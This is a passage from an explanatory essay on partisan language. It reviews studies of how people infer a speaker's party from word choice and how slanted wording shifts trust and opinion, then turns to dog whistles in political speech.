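Combining weak cues from several words could explain the rise. A person who leans toward the correct party on 53% of single words, judges each of five words independently and goes with the majority would be correct about 56% of the time, close to the 57.2% in the study. An ideal observer would do much better, since five independent words, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, give a combined ratio of about 3.7 and a 79% probability for the correct party.

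Lists this one-sided would also be rare in ordinary speech. If speakers chose only between the two synonyms in each pair, a likelihood ratio of 1.3 in each direction would mean that a Republican picks the Republican word about 57% of the time, and picks five in a row only about 6% of the time. Most speakers mix the two vocabularies, so a listener would usually get a weaker clue than the participants did, unless the speaker chose partisan words on purpose.

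### Were Republican words really easier?

Participants classified 64.7% of the Republican lists correctly, but only 49.8% of the Democratic ones. Sloman and colleagues suggest that people had heard more Republican speech, since Republicans had held the presidency and both houses of Congress for the two years before the experiments. Trump's unusual rhetoric may also have been easier to remember. In Kish's *The Politics of Synonyms* (2021), Oppenheimer suggests that people may notice the other party's language more readily than their own, and most of the participants were liberals.

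Study 2 fits none of these explanations well. Its participants were also mostly Democrats, but they were right 53.7% of the time when looking for the Democratic word and only 50.4% when looking for the Republican one. Differences in how partisan the words were don't help explain the results either, because in both Study 2 and Study 3a, the party whose words people recognized better had slightly less partisan words on average.

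The accuracy gap between Republican and Democratic lists in Study 3b may come from a general tendency to answer "Republican". People gave that answer for 64.7% of the Republican lists, but also for 50.2% of the Democratic ones. This tendency would raise accuracy on Republican lists and lower it on Democratic lists, even if people knew both vocabularies equally well. The overall accuracy of 57.2% is more reliable than the figure for either party because these effects largely cancel out.

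The exclusions in Study 2 may also have removed attentive people who were guessing. The researchers repeated two pairs and excluded anyone who answered either of them differently the second time, which removed 79 of 175 people. This was meant to catch people who weren't paying attention, but an attentive person who guessed at random each time would fail three times in four. Sloman and colleagues report that the exclusions didn't change their main results.

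These small effects might be weaker or stronger when the words appear in sentences. A listener who hears a whole paragraph may ignore whether the speaker says "kinds" or "types". But context could also help people guess, since someone who hears "walls" in a speech about the Mexican border has more reason to think of a party than someone who reads the word alone.

### Crediting pleasant words to one's own side

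Participants made little use of real differences between the parties but relied heavily on one that barely exists. In *To laugh or to cry*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and DeDeo (2018) gave 173 people ten pairs of pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "laugh/cry" and "useful/useless". These were apparently extra pairs in the same survey as Study 2. Again, some participants were asked to pick the word a Democrat was more likely to say, and others the word a Republican was more likely to say.

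Democrats linked the pleasant word in a pair to their own party, or the unpleasant word to the other party, in 71% of their answers. Republicans did so in 66% of theirs, and in 88% for "laugh/cry". The only pair that didn't show this pattern was "famous/unknown", perhaps because fame isn't obviously good.

In a second experiment, 201 people rated 20 words one at a time on the same six-point scale as in Study 1. The average rating for "accurate" was 2.76 among Democrats and 4.70 among Republicans, so each group thought its own side was more likely to say it. For "blame", the averages were 4.52 among Democrats and 2.78 among Republicans, so each group thought the other side was more likely to say it.

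In Congress, however, Republican speech was only about 0.03 standard deviations more positive than Democratic speech. Listeners who rely on pleasantness will therefore be right about half the time, and Republicans and Democrats will reach opposite conclusions about the same speaker. The researchers don't know whether people were favoring their own side or just connecting it with familiar words, since pleasant words are more common in everyday language.

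The same habit may explain some of the worst results in Study 2. House Republicans used "support", "give" and "provides" more than Democrats did, but participants tended to think Republicans would say "oppose", "deny" and "eliminates". Of the 96 participants, 50 were Democrats and only 19 were Republicans.

### Descriptions of people whose party is known

A listener can infer much more from praise or criticism when the target's party is known. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) recruited 2,873 people to read four-word descriptions of Democrats or Republicans and guess whether the writer was a Republican, a Democrat or an independent. They guessed correctly for 60.1% of human-written descriptions, compared with 33% by chance. The readers knew which party each list described, so they could reasonably take insults aimed at Republicans as a sign that the writer was a Democrat.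 The study therefore mostly tested whether people can recognize attitudes toward a party, not whether they know which synonyms its members prefer.

Listeners can also use a less obvious clue, which is how abstractly a speaker describes someone's behavior. People tend to describe the good behavior of someone in their own group abstractly, as a trait ("Peter is helpful"), and bad behavior concretely, as a single act. For someone in another group, they tend to do the reverse. Psychologists call this the linguistic intergroup bias. In four studies reported in *Inferring Identity From Language*, Shanette Porter, Michelle Rheinschmidt-Same and Jennifer Richeson tested whether listeners can use this bias to infer a speaker's group.

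The Association for Psychological Science describes one of the experiments in *We Infer a Speaker's Social Identity from Subtle Linguistic Cues*. Participants learned indirectly that a man named Peter was either a Democrat or a Republican. They then read an unknown speaker's account of Peter being helpful on one occasion and rude on another. In one version, the speaker says Peter "is helpful" when a person in a wheelchair needs to get up a ramp, and describes his rudeness only as an action. In the other, the speaker says Peter "pushes the wheelchair up the ramp" and describes his rudeness as a trait.

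Readers of the first version were more likely to think that the speaker and Peter belonged to the same group. This was true whether Peter was a Democrat or a Republican, and another study found the same pattern when he was a Christian. Participants made these inferences even without being asked to classify the speaker. Their own politics didn't noticeably affect their guesses, unlike in the experiments with pleasant words. But the clue works only if the speaker describes someone whose group the listener knows, so it wouldn't help identify the party of a speaker who talked only about tax rates.

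The invented accounts also made the contrast very clear. *How people talk about each other* (2022) tested people and computer models on a more natural version of the task, using tweets in which members of Congress mentioned one another. The models were better than people at telling whether the writer and the colleague mentioned belonged to the same party. Real messages may therefore contain clues that readers miss, although the people judged only a small part of the data and the models may have relied on quirks of the dataset.

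### Whole posts are much easier

People identify a speaker's party far more accurately from complete messages than from single words. Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, used 500 tweets of at least 100 characters that American politicians posted in the two months before the 2020 election, half from each party. Workers on Mechanical Turk identified the politician's party from a single tweet 80.4% of the time on average, and three researchers with doctorates in political science or related fields averaged 83.0%. Taking the most common answer among ten workers raised accuracy to 85.4%.

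The figure for individual workers is probably too high for the general public, because the workers were screened. *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (Törnberg, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that only workers with a special qualification could take part and that Törnberg rejected work that was no better than random guessing. In a trial without strict quality checks, average accuracy was about the same as chance, perhaps because many people don't know how politicians talk, or because many of the workers were careless. Every group of human coders in the earlier version leaned toward answering "Democrat", the opposite of the lean in Study 3b.

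The tweets also differed in much more than vocabulary. One complained that Vice President Pence had held a "superspreader event" in Wisconsin while the state's hospitals were filling with COVID-19 patients. Two computer programs trained to recognize politicians' parties misclassified the tweet because it contained no strongly partisan wording. A person can easily identify the party by knowing that Republicans were unlikely to describe their own vice president's event that way.

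Reasoning from content can also mislead people. Eight of ten workers and two of three experts thought a Republican's tweet supporting Down Syndrome Awareness Month came from a Democrat. They may have associated support for disabled people with Democrats, but they could instead have associated the tweet with the Republican campaign against abortion, in which Down syndrome is a common subject.

A simple program trained on 10,000 other tweets by politicians classified 79.2% of the tweets correctly, using only which words appeared in them. The words alone therefore contained enough information to match the average worker's accuracy. The workers probably used a different method, though, because the synonym experiments give little reason to think that people know the word frequencies the program used.

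Longer samples make the task easier still. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had five people read Reddit users' comments and guess whether each user sided with the Republicans or the Democrats. The readers were right 85% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 92% of the time. The researchers had selected users whose comments consistently earned approval in a large conservative or Democratic forum, so these were unusually clear cases, and most people who discuss politics occasionally would be harder to place.

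Stereotypes about other groups can interfere with political guesses. Carpenter, Preotiuc-Pietro and colleagues, in *Real Men Don't Say "Cute"*, looked for words that mislead readers about a writer. More than 3,000 people guessed the gender, age, education or politics of Twitter users from 20 posts each. They were right 68% of the time on average across these categories, according to Penn Today. Business Insider's *You will probably be stereotyped if you use these words* reports that the stereotypes were most accurate for politics, but that participants wrongly treated tweets about sports and family as political clues. They seem to have relied on gender stereotypes when they had no better evidence, and to have exaggerated the connection between gender and party. Gender stereotypes may also have helped the participants in Study 2 with "man/woman" and "father/mother", where the stereotype happened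 to match the House record.

### What voters do know about the parties

People can often guess a politician's party from a post because they know something about what each party wants. UC Merced's *Theodoridis Published in Political Behavior* (2019) describes an experiment by Goggin, Henderson and Theodoridis in which voters guessed the party or ideology of invented candidates. The researchers randomly varied the candidates' issue priorities and biographical details to measure how each one affected the guesses. Voters who knew a lot about politics and voters who knew little mostly agreed about which issues went with which party, but they had more trouble linking biographical details to a party.

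Voters' knowledge of party associations has gaps. *As the Midterms Approach, Voters Generally Affiliate Specific Issues With One Party*, a 2022 poll by the progressive polling group Data for Progress, found that 39% of voters associated more bike lanes with Democrats and 6% with Republicans. More than half didn't link the policy to one party.

Voters also disagreed about which party favored lower taxes for people earning $75,000 or less. Among all voters, 47% named the Democrats and 24% the Republicans, but among Republicans, 42% named their own party and 23% the Democrats. Republicans may have been crediting their own party with a popular policy, much as participants did with pleasant words, and may also have been relying on its long record of campaigning for tax cuts. A politician who promised to cut taxes for these earners would therefore sound like a Democrat to some listeners and a Republican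 to others.

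## How partisan wording changes trust and opinion

People may trust a speaker more or less because they can tell which side the speaker is on. In *Partisan language in a polarized world*, Walker, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,121 American Democrats and Republicans. They described each of several disputed political events in liberal, conservative and neutral terms. For example, participants read that someone had acted to "expand voting rights" (liberal), "reduce election security" (conservative) or "expand mail-in voting" (neutral).

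These phrases differ more than "estate tax" and "death tax" do. The liberal and conservative versions each express an opinion of the change, and only the neutral version describes what changed. The experiments therefore show what happens when speakers use openly slanted descriptions, not just different names for the same thing.

### Judging a stranger by one statement

In the first experiment, each description appeared as a public statement by a fictional person whose party wasn't stated. A detailed factual account of the event appeared beside it, and participants were told to treat that account as completely accurate. Differences in how they judged the speakers are therefore unlikely to be due to different beliefs about what had happened.

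In *More biased = more trustworthy?* (Dolan, 2025), participants rated how trustworthy, moral and open-minded the speaker seemed, how much criticism the speaker deserved, and how much they would like to discuss politics with the speaker. They also guessed the speaker's party.

Speakers who used the wording of the reader's own side earned more trust than neutral speakers, and speakers who used the other side's wording earned far less. Ratings of morality and open-mindedness followed the same pattern. The open-mindedness result is the most surprising. According to *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023), a dissertation with an earlier version of the work, readers thought someone who gave an account slanted toward the readers' side was more open-minded than someone who gave no opinion.

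Walker told Dolan that neutral wording was the best way to earn trust from both parties. If that also holds for average trust in an evenly divided audience, partisan wording must lose a speaker more trust among opponents than it gains among allies. For example, if the loss were three times as large as the gain, partisan wording would raise average trust only if more than three-quarters of the audience were on the speaker's side. A speaker who knows that the whole audience is on one side doesn't have this reason to stay neutral.

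Language that expresses moral emotion has similar effects. *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes* (2025) reports that when people share messages with such language, members of their own party see them as identifying more strongly with the party, and members of the other party see them as less open-minded and less worth talking to.

### Party, agreement or accuracy

Participants rated a speaker more favorably the more strongly they believed the speaker belonged to their own party, as we would expect if the wording signaled political identity. But the causation could also be reversed. A reader who likes a statement for some other reason may assume that a fellow partisan made it, just as people attributed pleasant words such as "laugh" to their own side.

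Readers may also trust people who agree with them. Someone who says that a law will "reduce election security" evidently dislikes the law, and a reader who also dislikes it might trust them whatever the speaker's party. The House debate on the estate tax left the same question open.

Research on political correctness suggests that people's attitudes toward the group being discussed can matter more than which party a way of speaking is usually associated with. Liberals usually react better than conservatives do to politically correct speakers, but Behavioral Scientist's *Reactions to Political Correctness Are Not Inherently Partisan* describes experiments in which this pattern reversed when the speaker was talking about certain groups. Politically correct speakers could then seem inauthentic to liberals and warm to conservatives. This suggests that conservatives care more about whether a speaker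 shows respect for people they sympathize with than about whether the language sounds liberal. But respect for a group that conservatives favor may itself make a speaker sound conservative, so the language could still signal political identity.

Finally, participants could compare each statement with the factual account. A Democrat might read about an expansion of mail-in voting, decide that "reduce election security" was an unfair summary, and distrust the speaker for that reason. Both Democrats and Republicans accepted the neutral statements as accurate.

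However, loaded wording doesn't always make a speaker seem dishonest. In *Controlling the narrative* (2021), Walker, Turpin and colleagues found that 1,906 Americans judged an act more favorably when "enhanced interrogation" or a similar euphemism was used instead of a harsher term such as "torture". Participants considered both kinds of description largely truthful and, according to Walker's dissertation, trusted the speakers considerably more than they trusted liars. Readers may be less forgiving when a loaded term comes from their political opponents.

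The first experiment shows that slanted wording affects trust in a speaker when readers aren't told the speaker's party, but not how much of the effect depends on readers' guesses about the party.

### When each side reads its own version

The second experiment measured opinions of the events themselves. Some participants saw only a short description, in liberal, conservative or neutral wording, and others also received detailed information. Both groups then said how much they agreed with the action.

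Wording that matched participants' politics made their opinions more extreme. Democrats and Republicans who each read their own side's version of an event therefore disagreed more than those who read a neutral version. Extra detail reduced this effect but didn't remove it. Walker's dissertation likewise reports that euphemisms such as "enhanced interrogation" had less influence on people who knew more about the act.

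Framing is a good explanation for why detail matters. A reader who knows only that a state will "expand voting rights" has to imagine what will change, and the phrase suggests something good, while a factual account of the changes leaves less to imagine.

Framing could explain why these readers moved apart, because the two parties had read different phrases. A frame should push both parties in the same direction, so if "expand voting rights" makes everyone like the change more and "reduce election security" makes everyone like it less, then Democrats who read the first phrase and Republicans who read the second will move apart even if neither phrase works as a partisan signal. A better test is how Democrats react to "reduce election security". They should like the change less if the phrase works as a frame, and ignore the phrase or like the change more if it works as a signal from the other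 side.

Readers can also infer from wording which party favors a policy, even when they don't know who wrote the description. A Republican who sees "reduce election security" may conclude that Republicans oppose the change and decide to oppose it too. That reader would be responding to the party's apparent position, which doesn't require trusting the writer.

### Removing a phrase from the news

In April 2013, the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, banned "illegal immigrant" from its reports, which many American newspapers and broadcasters reprint with few or no changes. Djourelova (2023), in *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, used the ban to test the effect of wording outside the laboratory, comparing opinion before and after it in places whose newspapers relied on the AP to different degrees.

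Newspapers don't always credit the AP, so Djourelova also used a program that compared the opening of each article with the AP's reports from the previous day. The program counted an article as copied if more than half of its text was identical. Even among almost word-for-word copies, at most 60% credited the AP, according to Djourelova's *Online Appendix* (2023), so many readers would have thought their local newspaper had chosen the words.

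*Media Persuasion through Slanted Language* (Djourelova, 2020) reports that after the AP banned the term "illegal immigrant," the number of articles mentioning it fell by 28% in outlets that relied on the AP, relative to other outlets. Opinion moved less, according to the American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023). Support for more border security fell by 0.8 percentage points more in counties one standard deviation higher in reliance on the AP, which is about 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Support also fell for letting police question people they suspect of being in the country illegally, and for fining businesses that employ unauthorized immigrants.

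The timing fits the ban. In 2010 and 2011, the trend in support for border security did not differ significantly between counties that relied heavily on the AP and other counties. By 2014, a clear difference had appeared. Reliance on Reuters, another news agency, had no such effect. Reuters didn't adjust its language until 2014, and then less abruptly. The AP effect was strongest among people who read the news often.

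In an appendix analysis that gives some reason for caution, Djourelova found no relationship between how often local newspapers used "illegal immigrant" and support for border security, after accounting for lasting differences between counties and for national trends. The effect appears only when the analysis uses just the part of the change in wording that reliance on the AP predicts. By that estimate, a 10-percentage-point fall in the phrase's share of articles about immigrants lowers support by about 4.5 points. Phrase counts for individual newspapers are noisy, which would weaken the relationship in the simpler analysis and may explain why the two results differ. Reliance on the AP may also have affected opinion through something other than this phrase.

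Several findings support framing, rather than party signaling, as the explanation. The AP's coverage was otherwise about as slanted as before. Readers' voting didn't change, and neither did their views on abortion, gay marriage or any of the other seven topics Djourelova checked. The effect on immigration views was strongest among moderates and readers in places with few immigrants, who may have had weaker opinions to begin with. If the wording had worked as a party signal, it should have divided readers by party.

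The test on other topics is weaker than it looks, though. A reader might trust the newspaper more after deciding it had become less Republican, but still have no reason to change their mind about abortion unless the newspaper was arguing about it. Asking readers how much they trusted the newspaper would have been a more direct test.

After the ban, the AP mostly stopped mentioning legal status directly, although it allowed substitutes such as "living in the country illegally". Readers therefore lost some information along with the loaded phrase. The AP also did not adopt the Democrats' vocabulary. In the congressional speeches that Djourelova used to identify partisan phrases, "country illegally" was a Republican phrase, just as "illegal immigrant" was.

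### Changing one name in a survey question

Survey experiments can change only the label for a group or policy. Djourelova's appendix compares several such experiments on immigration, including studies by Pearson, Knoll, Merolla, Ommundsen, Rucker and their colleagues. The table lists the comparisons that Djourelova classes as equivalence frames (different descriptions of the same thing). The last column gives the change in negative views of immigrants, or in support for restrictive policies, when the first label replaces the second. The figures are percentages of the average under the second label, not percentage points.

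| Study | First label | Second label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson (2010) | "undocumented workers" | "illegal aliens" | −10.6% |
| Knoll and colleagues (2011) | "undocumented immigrants" | "illegal immigrants" | No effect |
| Merolla and colleagues (2013) | "undocumented" or "unauthorized" | "illegal" | No effect |
| Ommundsen and colleagues (2014) | "undocumented immigrant" | "illegal immigrant" | −8.1% |
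| Ommundsen and colleagues (2014) | "illegal immigrant" or "undocumented immigrant" | "illegal alien" | +12.7% |
| Rucker and colleagues (2019) | "undocumented immigrants" | "illegal immigrants" | −9.1% |

Three of the five studies found that the softer label reduced hostility, and two found no effect. In one result, "illegal alien" unexpectedly produced milder views than the other two labels did. Pearson's percentage is approximate because it relies on Djourelova's assumption that one group's average was at the middle of the scale. Pearson reported the difference between the groups but not their averages.

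Djourelova also converts the results into persuasion rates, which are meant to show what share of the people who could be persuaded were persuaded. If b₁ is the share who hold the restrictive view under the softer label and b₂ is the share under the harsher one, the persuasion rate is

f = (b₂ − b₁) / (1 − b₁)

If 60% of people support deportation under the softer label and 65% under the harsher one, the harsher label has persuaded 5 of the 40 people in every hundred who didn't already support it, a persuasion rate of 12.5%. Where the labels in the table had an effect, the rates were between 11.5% and 14.7%. These rates are calculated from average answers rather than counts of people. Djourelova treats an average of 2.5 on a five-point scale as if 37.5% of respondents supported the policy and the rest didn't.

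Wording that drew attention to a different aspect of the subject, called an emphasis frame, often had larger effects. Merolla and colleagues found no effect from changing the label for immigrants, but negative views were 17.8% lower when a question used "opportunity to become citizen" instead of "amnesty". Rucker and colleagues found that replacing "illegal" with "undocumented" lowered negative views by 9.1%, while dropping the adjective lowered them by 29.1%. The AP's reporters mostly dropped the adjective, so their change should have had more influence than a switch to a softer synonym.

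Calling the estate tax the "death tax" makes little difference to support for repeal. The three-point gap between the two names in the 2002 National Election Studies wasn't statistically significant. A writer quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Framing Is Massively Overrated* (2014) reports that polls by several other organizations found similar results. The writer also cites political scientist Larry Bartels, who found no evidence that the tax had ever been popular since Congress adopted it in 1916. President Calvin Coolidge was already urging repeal in the 1920s. Republicans therefore didn't need the new name to turn the public against the tax.

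These null results are hard to reconcile with two earlier findings. Schaffner and Atkinson found that the name changes beliefs about who pays the tax, and Sides found that correcting such beliefs raises support for it. Together, these findings imply that the name should also affect support.

The harsher name may raise support for repeal by too little for a survey to detect. Suppose it gives 20% of respondents a mistaken belief about who pays, and 15% of those respondents switch to favoring repeal as a result. Support would rise by 0.20 × 0.15, or three percentage points. In a survey of 1,500 people, half of whom see each name, the margin of error on the difference would be more than four points. The null results are therefore good evidence against a large effect but not against a small one.

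Survey questions mainly test framing, because respondents have little reason to care about the politics of whoever wrote the question. Some may guess that a pollster who says "death tax" is a Republican, but they aren't deciding whether to believe the pollster. Walker, Fugelsang and Koehler did ask people to judge a speaker, but used phrases that also revealed the speaker's opinion. None of these studies tests whether readers trust two speakers with the same opinion differently because one of them uses the readers' own political vocabulary.

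### How to separate a frame from a signal

Researchers could ask readers which party they think the speaker belongs to, as Walker and colleagues did, and then use mediation analysis to divide the effect of wording on trust into a part that passes through perceived party and a part that doesn't. In an invented example, in-group wording adds 1 point to readers' trust on a seven-point scale and 2 points to their confidence that the speaker shares their party. Among readers who saw the same wording, each extra point of confidence goes with 0.3 points more trust. The part that passes through perceived party is then 2 × 0.3, or 0.6 points, and the other 0.4 points come from something else.

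A mediation analysis assumes that no other factor affects both which party readers think the speaker belongs to and how much they trust the speaker. Agreement probably affects both, because readers who agree with a statement are likely to trust the speaker and assume the speaker shares their party. The analysis would then count some of the effect of agreement as an effect of signaling.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by stating the speaker's party and varying it separately from the wording. If Republican readers trust a speaker who says "death tax" only because the phrase suggests that the speaker is a Republican, the phrase should not increase their trust when they already know the speaker's party. If it still does, they must be responding to something besides the party label. Walker told Dolan that it is an open question whether knowing a speaker's politics limits the influence of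 partisan wording.

A second option is to hold the speaker's position constant. *The partisan penalty* does this for arguments by testing whether people give lower ratings to reasons typical of the other party even when they agree with the ideological position behind those reasons. To test wording, two speakers could both call for repealing the tax, with one calling it the "death tax" and the other the "estate tax". A Republican reader would agree with both, so agreement alone couldn't explain greater trust in the first. But "death tax" might still suggest that the speaker opposes the tax more strongly.

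Testing synonyms that the parties use at different rates, such as the "kinds" and "types" that Sloman and colleagues studied, would remove even that difference. But people are barely better than chance at linking such words to a party. If using "types" didn't increase trust among readers from the party that prefers it, the most likely reason would be that they hadn't noticed the signal.

Researchers could instead teach participants the signal. In the four experiments of *Signaling social identity in referential communication*, people referred to things in a simple communication task, and those whose goal was to show affiliation with a group preferred terms specific to that group. A follow-up could teach listeners that one group uses a certain neutral term, then test whether members of that group are more likely to believe a stranger's claims about an unrelated topic if the stranger has used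 the term. Any gain in trust would have to come from the signal, because the term itself would express no praise, blame or opinion.

Even a perfect experiment might not be able to attribute every effect to either the signal or the frame, because a signal can make a frame stronger. In *Republicans and Democrats process the implied meanings of Trump and Harris differently*, Dolan (2026) describes a study in which listeners were more likely to pick up a statement's implied meaning when they shared the politician's party. "Death tax" implies that everyone who dies will owe something. If Republicans recognize from the phrase that the speaker is a fellow Republican, and are therefore more likely to draw that conclusion, the phrase changes their view of the tax partly by signaling the speaker's party.

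The experiments in which a speaker described Peter's helpfulness and rudeness come closest to testing a signal that expresses no political opinion. Readers recognized the signal, but the evidence that it made them like the speaker more is weak. The Association for Psychological Science reports only a trend suggesting that readers' own group affiliations affected how much they liked the speaker.

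## Dog whistles and the conditions in which hidden signals pay

In the experiments by Walker, Fugelsang and Koehler, slanted wording seems to have lost speakers more trust on the other side than it gained them on their own. A speaker with a mixed audience would therefore want wording that allies recognize and opponents miss. A dog whistle is meant to do this, and is named after whistles that dogs can hear and people can't. In *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, the philosopher Saul (2018) traces the political use of the term to a 1988 article by Richard Morin of The Washington Post. Morin was writing about opinion polls in which respondents heard something in a question that the researchers did not. The term later came to mean mainly a deliberate trick by politicians.

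### Codes for insiders and cues that nobody notices

Some dog whistles are codes that insiders knowingly decode while everyone else hears an ordinary remark. Saul's *Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press) explains that white supremacists write "88" for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. But an 88 on a sweatshirt may just be the year its owner graduated. Saul calls this kind of dog whistle an "overt code", though "insider code" is a clearer name because the code is overt only to insiders.

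George W. Bush used a dog whistle in his 2003 State of the Union address, when he spoke of "wonder-working power" in the goodness, idealism and faith of the American people. Most listeners heard a routine compliment, but fundamentalist Christians know the phrase as a name for the power of Christ. Saul thinks they could have taken it as a hidden claim that Christ's power is at work in Americans' goodness, or just as a sign that Bush talked the way they do. Some Christians have told Saul that the hidden claim would be heresy, so for them only the second reading is possible, in which the phrase signals Bush's identity but no policy position.

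Bush's remarks about the Dred Scott case did involve a policy. In that 1857 case, the Supreme Court held that no Black person could be a US citizen. Opponents of abortion often compare the decision to Roe v. Wade, the 1973 ruling that established a right to abortion, so they understood from Bush's criticism of Dred Scott that he wanted Roe overturned. Other listeners only wondered why a modern politician would bother to oppose slavery.

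Other dog whistles work on listeners who don't notice them, and Saul calls these "covert effect" dog whistles. The best-known example comes from George H. W. Bush's 1988 presidential campaign against Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts. An advertisement told the story of Willie Horton, a convicted murderer who committed further violent crimes while on furlough from a Massachusetts prison. It never mentioned race, but it showed the face of Horton, who was Black. The political psychologist Tali Mendelberg found that exposure to the advertisement made racially resentful voters more likely to favor Bush. (Racial resentment is, roughly, the belief that Black Americans no longer face much discrimination and have received more than they deserve.) This effect began to weaken once the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called the advertisement racist. Mendelberg concluded that the advertisement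 had made existing attitudes influence people's votes without their noticing, and that voters who did notice set those attitudes aside.

Adding the words "inner city" to a survey question can have a similar effect. Saul describes an experiment in which Hurwitz and Peffley asked people whether they would rather spend money on prisons for "violent criminals" or on antipoverty programs. They asked some respondents about "violent inner city criminals" instead. Answers to the first version were unrelated to people's racial attitudes. When the question included "inner city," people who held negative stereotypes of Black Americans and thought the justice system racially fair became more likely to choose prisons, and people with the opposite views became less likely to.

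This result makes it harder to tell a frame from an identity signal by comparing readers of different parties. "Inner city" divided the audience, as a signal should, but probably because it reminded each group of something it already believed, not because respondents had worked out which side the pollster was on. So Republicans and Democrats may react to a phrase in opposite ways without learning anything about the speaker.

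We can't be sure that people don't notice these cues. Jackson's criticism came late in the campaign, when much else was changing, so Mendelberg's experiments are better evidence. In them, racial resentment predicted people's policy preferences after an advertisement with an implicit racial message, but not after one with an explicit message. Still, people may have noticed the implicit message and become unwilling to act on it, or to admit to it, only when race was mentioned openly. Saul originally expected a racial message to fail with most white voters if they recognized it, but was no longer convinced after Donald Trump's election.

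A speaker can also pass on a dog whistle without knowing it. Television producers replayed the Horton advertisement many times in reports about crime and negative campaigning, and most of its audience saw it in those reports. Saul calls such repetitions "amplifier" dog whistles. Like the reporters who wrote "death tax" because their colleagues did, the producers repeated a signal without noticing it, but their audience didn't notice it either.

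### Is the hidden message part of the word's meaning?

The philosopher Jason Stanley argues that repetition can make the hidden message part of what a word means. On his account, if news reports keep pairing the word "welfare" with pictures of Black people in cities, the word comes to carry the added message that Black people are lazy, and every use of it passes that message on.

Saul objects that the effect depends too much on the audience and the context. A Black speaker could tell a left-wing Black audience that her mother was on welfare while earning an engineering degree, and nobody would hear an insult. An experiment by Valentino and colleagues on a campaign advertisement also counts against Stanley. When the advertisement criticized "wasteful" government spending, viewers' racial resentment had more influence on which candidate they preferred, even if the pictures showed only neutral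 images such as medical files and the Statue of Liberty. But when the pictures contradicted racial stereotypes, for example by showing Black families during a line about hard-working Americans, that influence disappeared. If the hidden message were part of the words' meaning, changing the pictures shouldn't have removed it.

*Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology* (McCready, 2020) adds two arguments that a dog whistle's hidden message is not part of the word's ordinary meaning. First, nobody fully understands a slur without knowing that it is insulting, but many people understand "welfare" without knowing its racial associations. Second, a person who has just used a slur for Germans can't coherently claim to have nothing against Germans, while a person who mentions that a friend is on welfare can easily deny having anything against social programs. Speakers need this deniability, and they would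 lose it if the hidden message were part of the word's ordinary meaning.

Justin Khoo has proposed that listeners simply combine the speaker's claim with what they already believe. A listener who thinks inner-city neighborhoods are Black neighborhoods will take a claim about the inner city as a claim about Black people. McCready replies that any other name for the same places should then work equally well, and that "downtown neighborhoods" doesn't. "Downtown" usually means a business district, though, so the estate tax is a better example. A listener's beliefs about the tax apply whether the speaker calls it the "estate tax" or the "death tax", but only "death tax" makes the speaker sound like a Republican. The expression itself must therefore carry some association, even if that association isn't part of its meaning.

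Saul suggested that insiders might decode Bush's Dred Scott remark by asking why anyone would say something so obvious and concluding that he must mean something else. McCready points out that this reverses the two audiences. Opponents of abortion don't find the remark odd, because they talk about the case all the time. Outsiders do find it odd, so they should be the ones looking for a hidden meaning. One possible reply is that outsiders do look for it but don't know enough to find it. The objection applies only to insider codes, because Saul explains covert-effect dog whistles differently, as acts that fail if the audience recognizes the intended effect, much as a lie fails if the listener sees that it is meant to deceive.

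Henderson and McCready, in *Signaling without Saying*, treat the hidden part as an inference about the speaker. Each listener has some idea of what kinds of people there are and how often each kind uses an expression. After hearing the expression, the listener updates by Bayes' rule:

P(p | m) ∝ P(p) × P(m | p)

Here p is a persona, a kind of person the speaker might be, and m is the message. P(p) is how likely the persona seemed before the message, P(m | p) is how likely such a person is to send it, and P(p | m) is how likely the persona seems after it. With two personas that start out equally likely, this is the same calculation that Gentzkow and colleagues used for an observer who guesses a speaker's party. But their observer knew the true frequencies, while these listeners rely on their own beliefs about them, and a speaker who uses a dog whistle exploits the differences among those beliefs.

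An invented example shows how. An insider and an outsider both think there is a 50% chance that a candidate is an evangelical Christian. The insider knows that evangelicals say "wonder-working power" 15 times as often as other people do, so after hearing it the insider is 94% sure. The outsider has never noticed a difference and stays at 50%. Suppose the insider approves of evangelicals and the outsider disapproves, so the candidate's score is the insider's probability that the candidate is evangelical minus the outsider's. A candidate who openly claims to be an evangelical gets 1 − 1 = 0, and one who gives no clue gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A candidate who uses the coded phrase gets 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44.

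A speaker gains from a dog whistle only when two listeners know different things. McCready notes that with only one listener, a dog whistle is no different from any other wording that reveals something about the speaker. The speaker then has nobody to hide the signal from and should choose whatever wording makes the best impression on that listener.

Henderson and McCready distinguish "identifying" dog whistles, which reveal only who the speaker is, from "enriching" ones, which also change what the sentence conveys to those who recognize the speaker. They count "wonder-working power" as identifying. Their example of an enriching one is the Republican congressman Paul Ryan's 2014 remark about men in "our inner cities" who don't work, which many people took to be about Black men.

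Their account fits "wonder-working power" better than "inner city". "Inner city" changed people's answers in Hurwitz and Peffley's survey, where respondents had little reason to think about who had written the question. An inference about the speaker can't easily explain that change, so covert-effect dog whistles probably need a separate explanation.

### A hymn phrase in a campaign speech

The political scientist Bethany Albertson tested Bush's phrase "wonder-working power", which comes from the hymn "There Is Power in the Blood", on people who knew it and people who didn't. In her 2006 study, published in 2015, participants watched a speech by Mike Reynolds, an invented candidate for Congress, about Americans who visit prisoners and shelter battered women. Only the last sentence varied: it contained the phrase in the coded version, was openly religious in a second version, and had no religious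 content in the control version.

The insiders were Pentecostals, members of a Christian movement in which the hymn is well known. Most of those who recognized the phrase said they knew it from church or a hymn and didn't mention Bush. This matters because people who remembered it from Bush's speech might have been reacting to a Republican cue. The outsiders came from a religiously diverse national sample. The averages are on five-point scales, where higher is better for the candidate.

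| Audience and question | Coded | Openly religious | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentecostals, first impression | 3.94 | 3.73 | 3.47 |
| Pentecostals, would vote for him | 3.51 | 3.42 | 3.27 |
| General sample, first impression | 3.61 | 3.44 | 3.66 |
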